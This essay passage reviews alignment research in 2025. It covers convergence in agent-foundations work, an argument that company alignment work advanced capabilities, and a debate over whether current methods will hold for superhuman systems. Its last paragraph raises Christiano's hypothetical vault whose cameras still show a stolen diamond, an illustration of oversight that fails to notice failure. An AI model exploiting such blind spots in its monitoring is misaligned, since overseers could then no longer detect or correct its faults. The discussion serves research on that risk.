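Arb Research's 2025 review opens with a remark about convergence from Abram Demski's essay *Research Reflections* (2025). The remark concerns agent foundations, not the whole field. Demski blames the earlier drift partly on the lack of a shared paradigm, so researchers follow their own sense of progress until two of them disagree on a matter of taste and part ways.

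After his conversation with Scott Garrabrant at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, Demski wrote a paper combining several lines of work he had admired from a distance, including Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Andrew Critch's ideas about the boundaries of agents. The boundaries agenda had lost its live entry by the 2025 review, so an idea can be in use after its agenda has dropped off the list. Sam Eisenstat wrote a paper on the nature of concepts that, in Demski's view, greatly advances the mathematics of Wentworth's programme, although Eisenstat disagrees with Wentworth about the philosophy. Soares had used Wentworth as an example of how little researchers help one another, and Eisenstat's paper is a small counterexample.

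Demski cautions that others may not share his impression, and that he developed Garrabrant's ideas in a way Garrabrant hadn't intended. One reader had noticed the same common pieces in people's work but couldn't yet say what they would add up to. A repeated survey would be better evidence. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 experts a standard list of questions, including what the first human-level AI would look like and what the safety community would have done in a world where it prevented a catastrophe. Their answers were more divided than outsiders might have guessed. Asking the same people again would show whether their views have converged.

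There may be a second convergence inside the companies. *What just happened?* describes with dismay a shared paradigm of "pragmatic alignment" at the three leading AI developers. It argues that alignment researchers helped advance AI capabilities in the name of safety, until the distinction between the two kinds of research lost most of its meaning. If that is right, the field has accumulated a lot, but a good part of it made AI systems more powerful. Reward models, for example, made chatbots both better behaved and far more useful as products.

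The two groups seem to be converging on different things. Wentworth would make the separation deliberate by recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who he thinks can see a way into the hard problems, and letting them form a community mostly apart from the current one. His model is ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment. Even there people disagreed about his essay. Vanessa Kosoy liked it, while Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of the organisers, accused him of not trying to understand the research he dismissed.

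### Whether current methods will be enough

Some researchers think the field's existing methods will be enough. According to Transformer, Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that people can get alignment wrong many times and learn from each mistake. He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage, because models cost so much to build, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly from one to the next. Leike agrees that developers can adjust their safeguards as the models change. If they are right, the field builds knowledge by replacing its methods quickly, since each replacement corrects a fault found in the last one.

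Leike also doubts that this will carry over to stronger systems. He describes today's work as alignment "on easy mode" because the models aren't yet superhuman. Greenblatt expects a lot to break down once models are far more capable than people. He has also written that international coordination and serious investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, so his worry is partly about how hard people will try. Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because their systems would have to become millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors.

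Garriga-Alonso's argument also depends on people noticing the failures they will learn from. Christiano and colleagues described a hypothetical vault in 2021 whose cameras still show the diamond after a burglar has taken it, so someone watching the cameras would not notice the theft.
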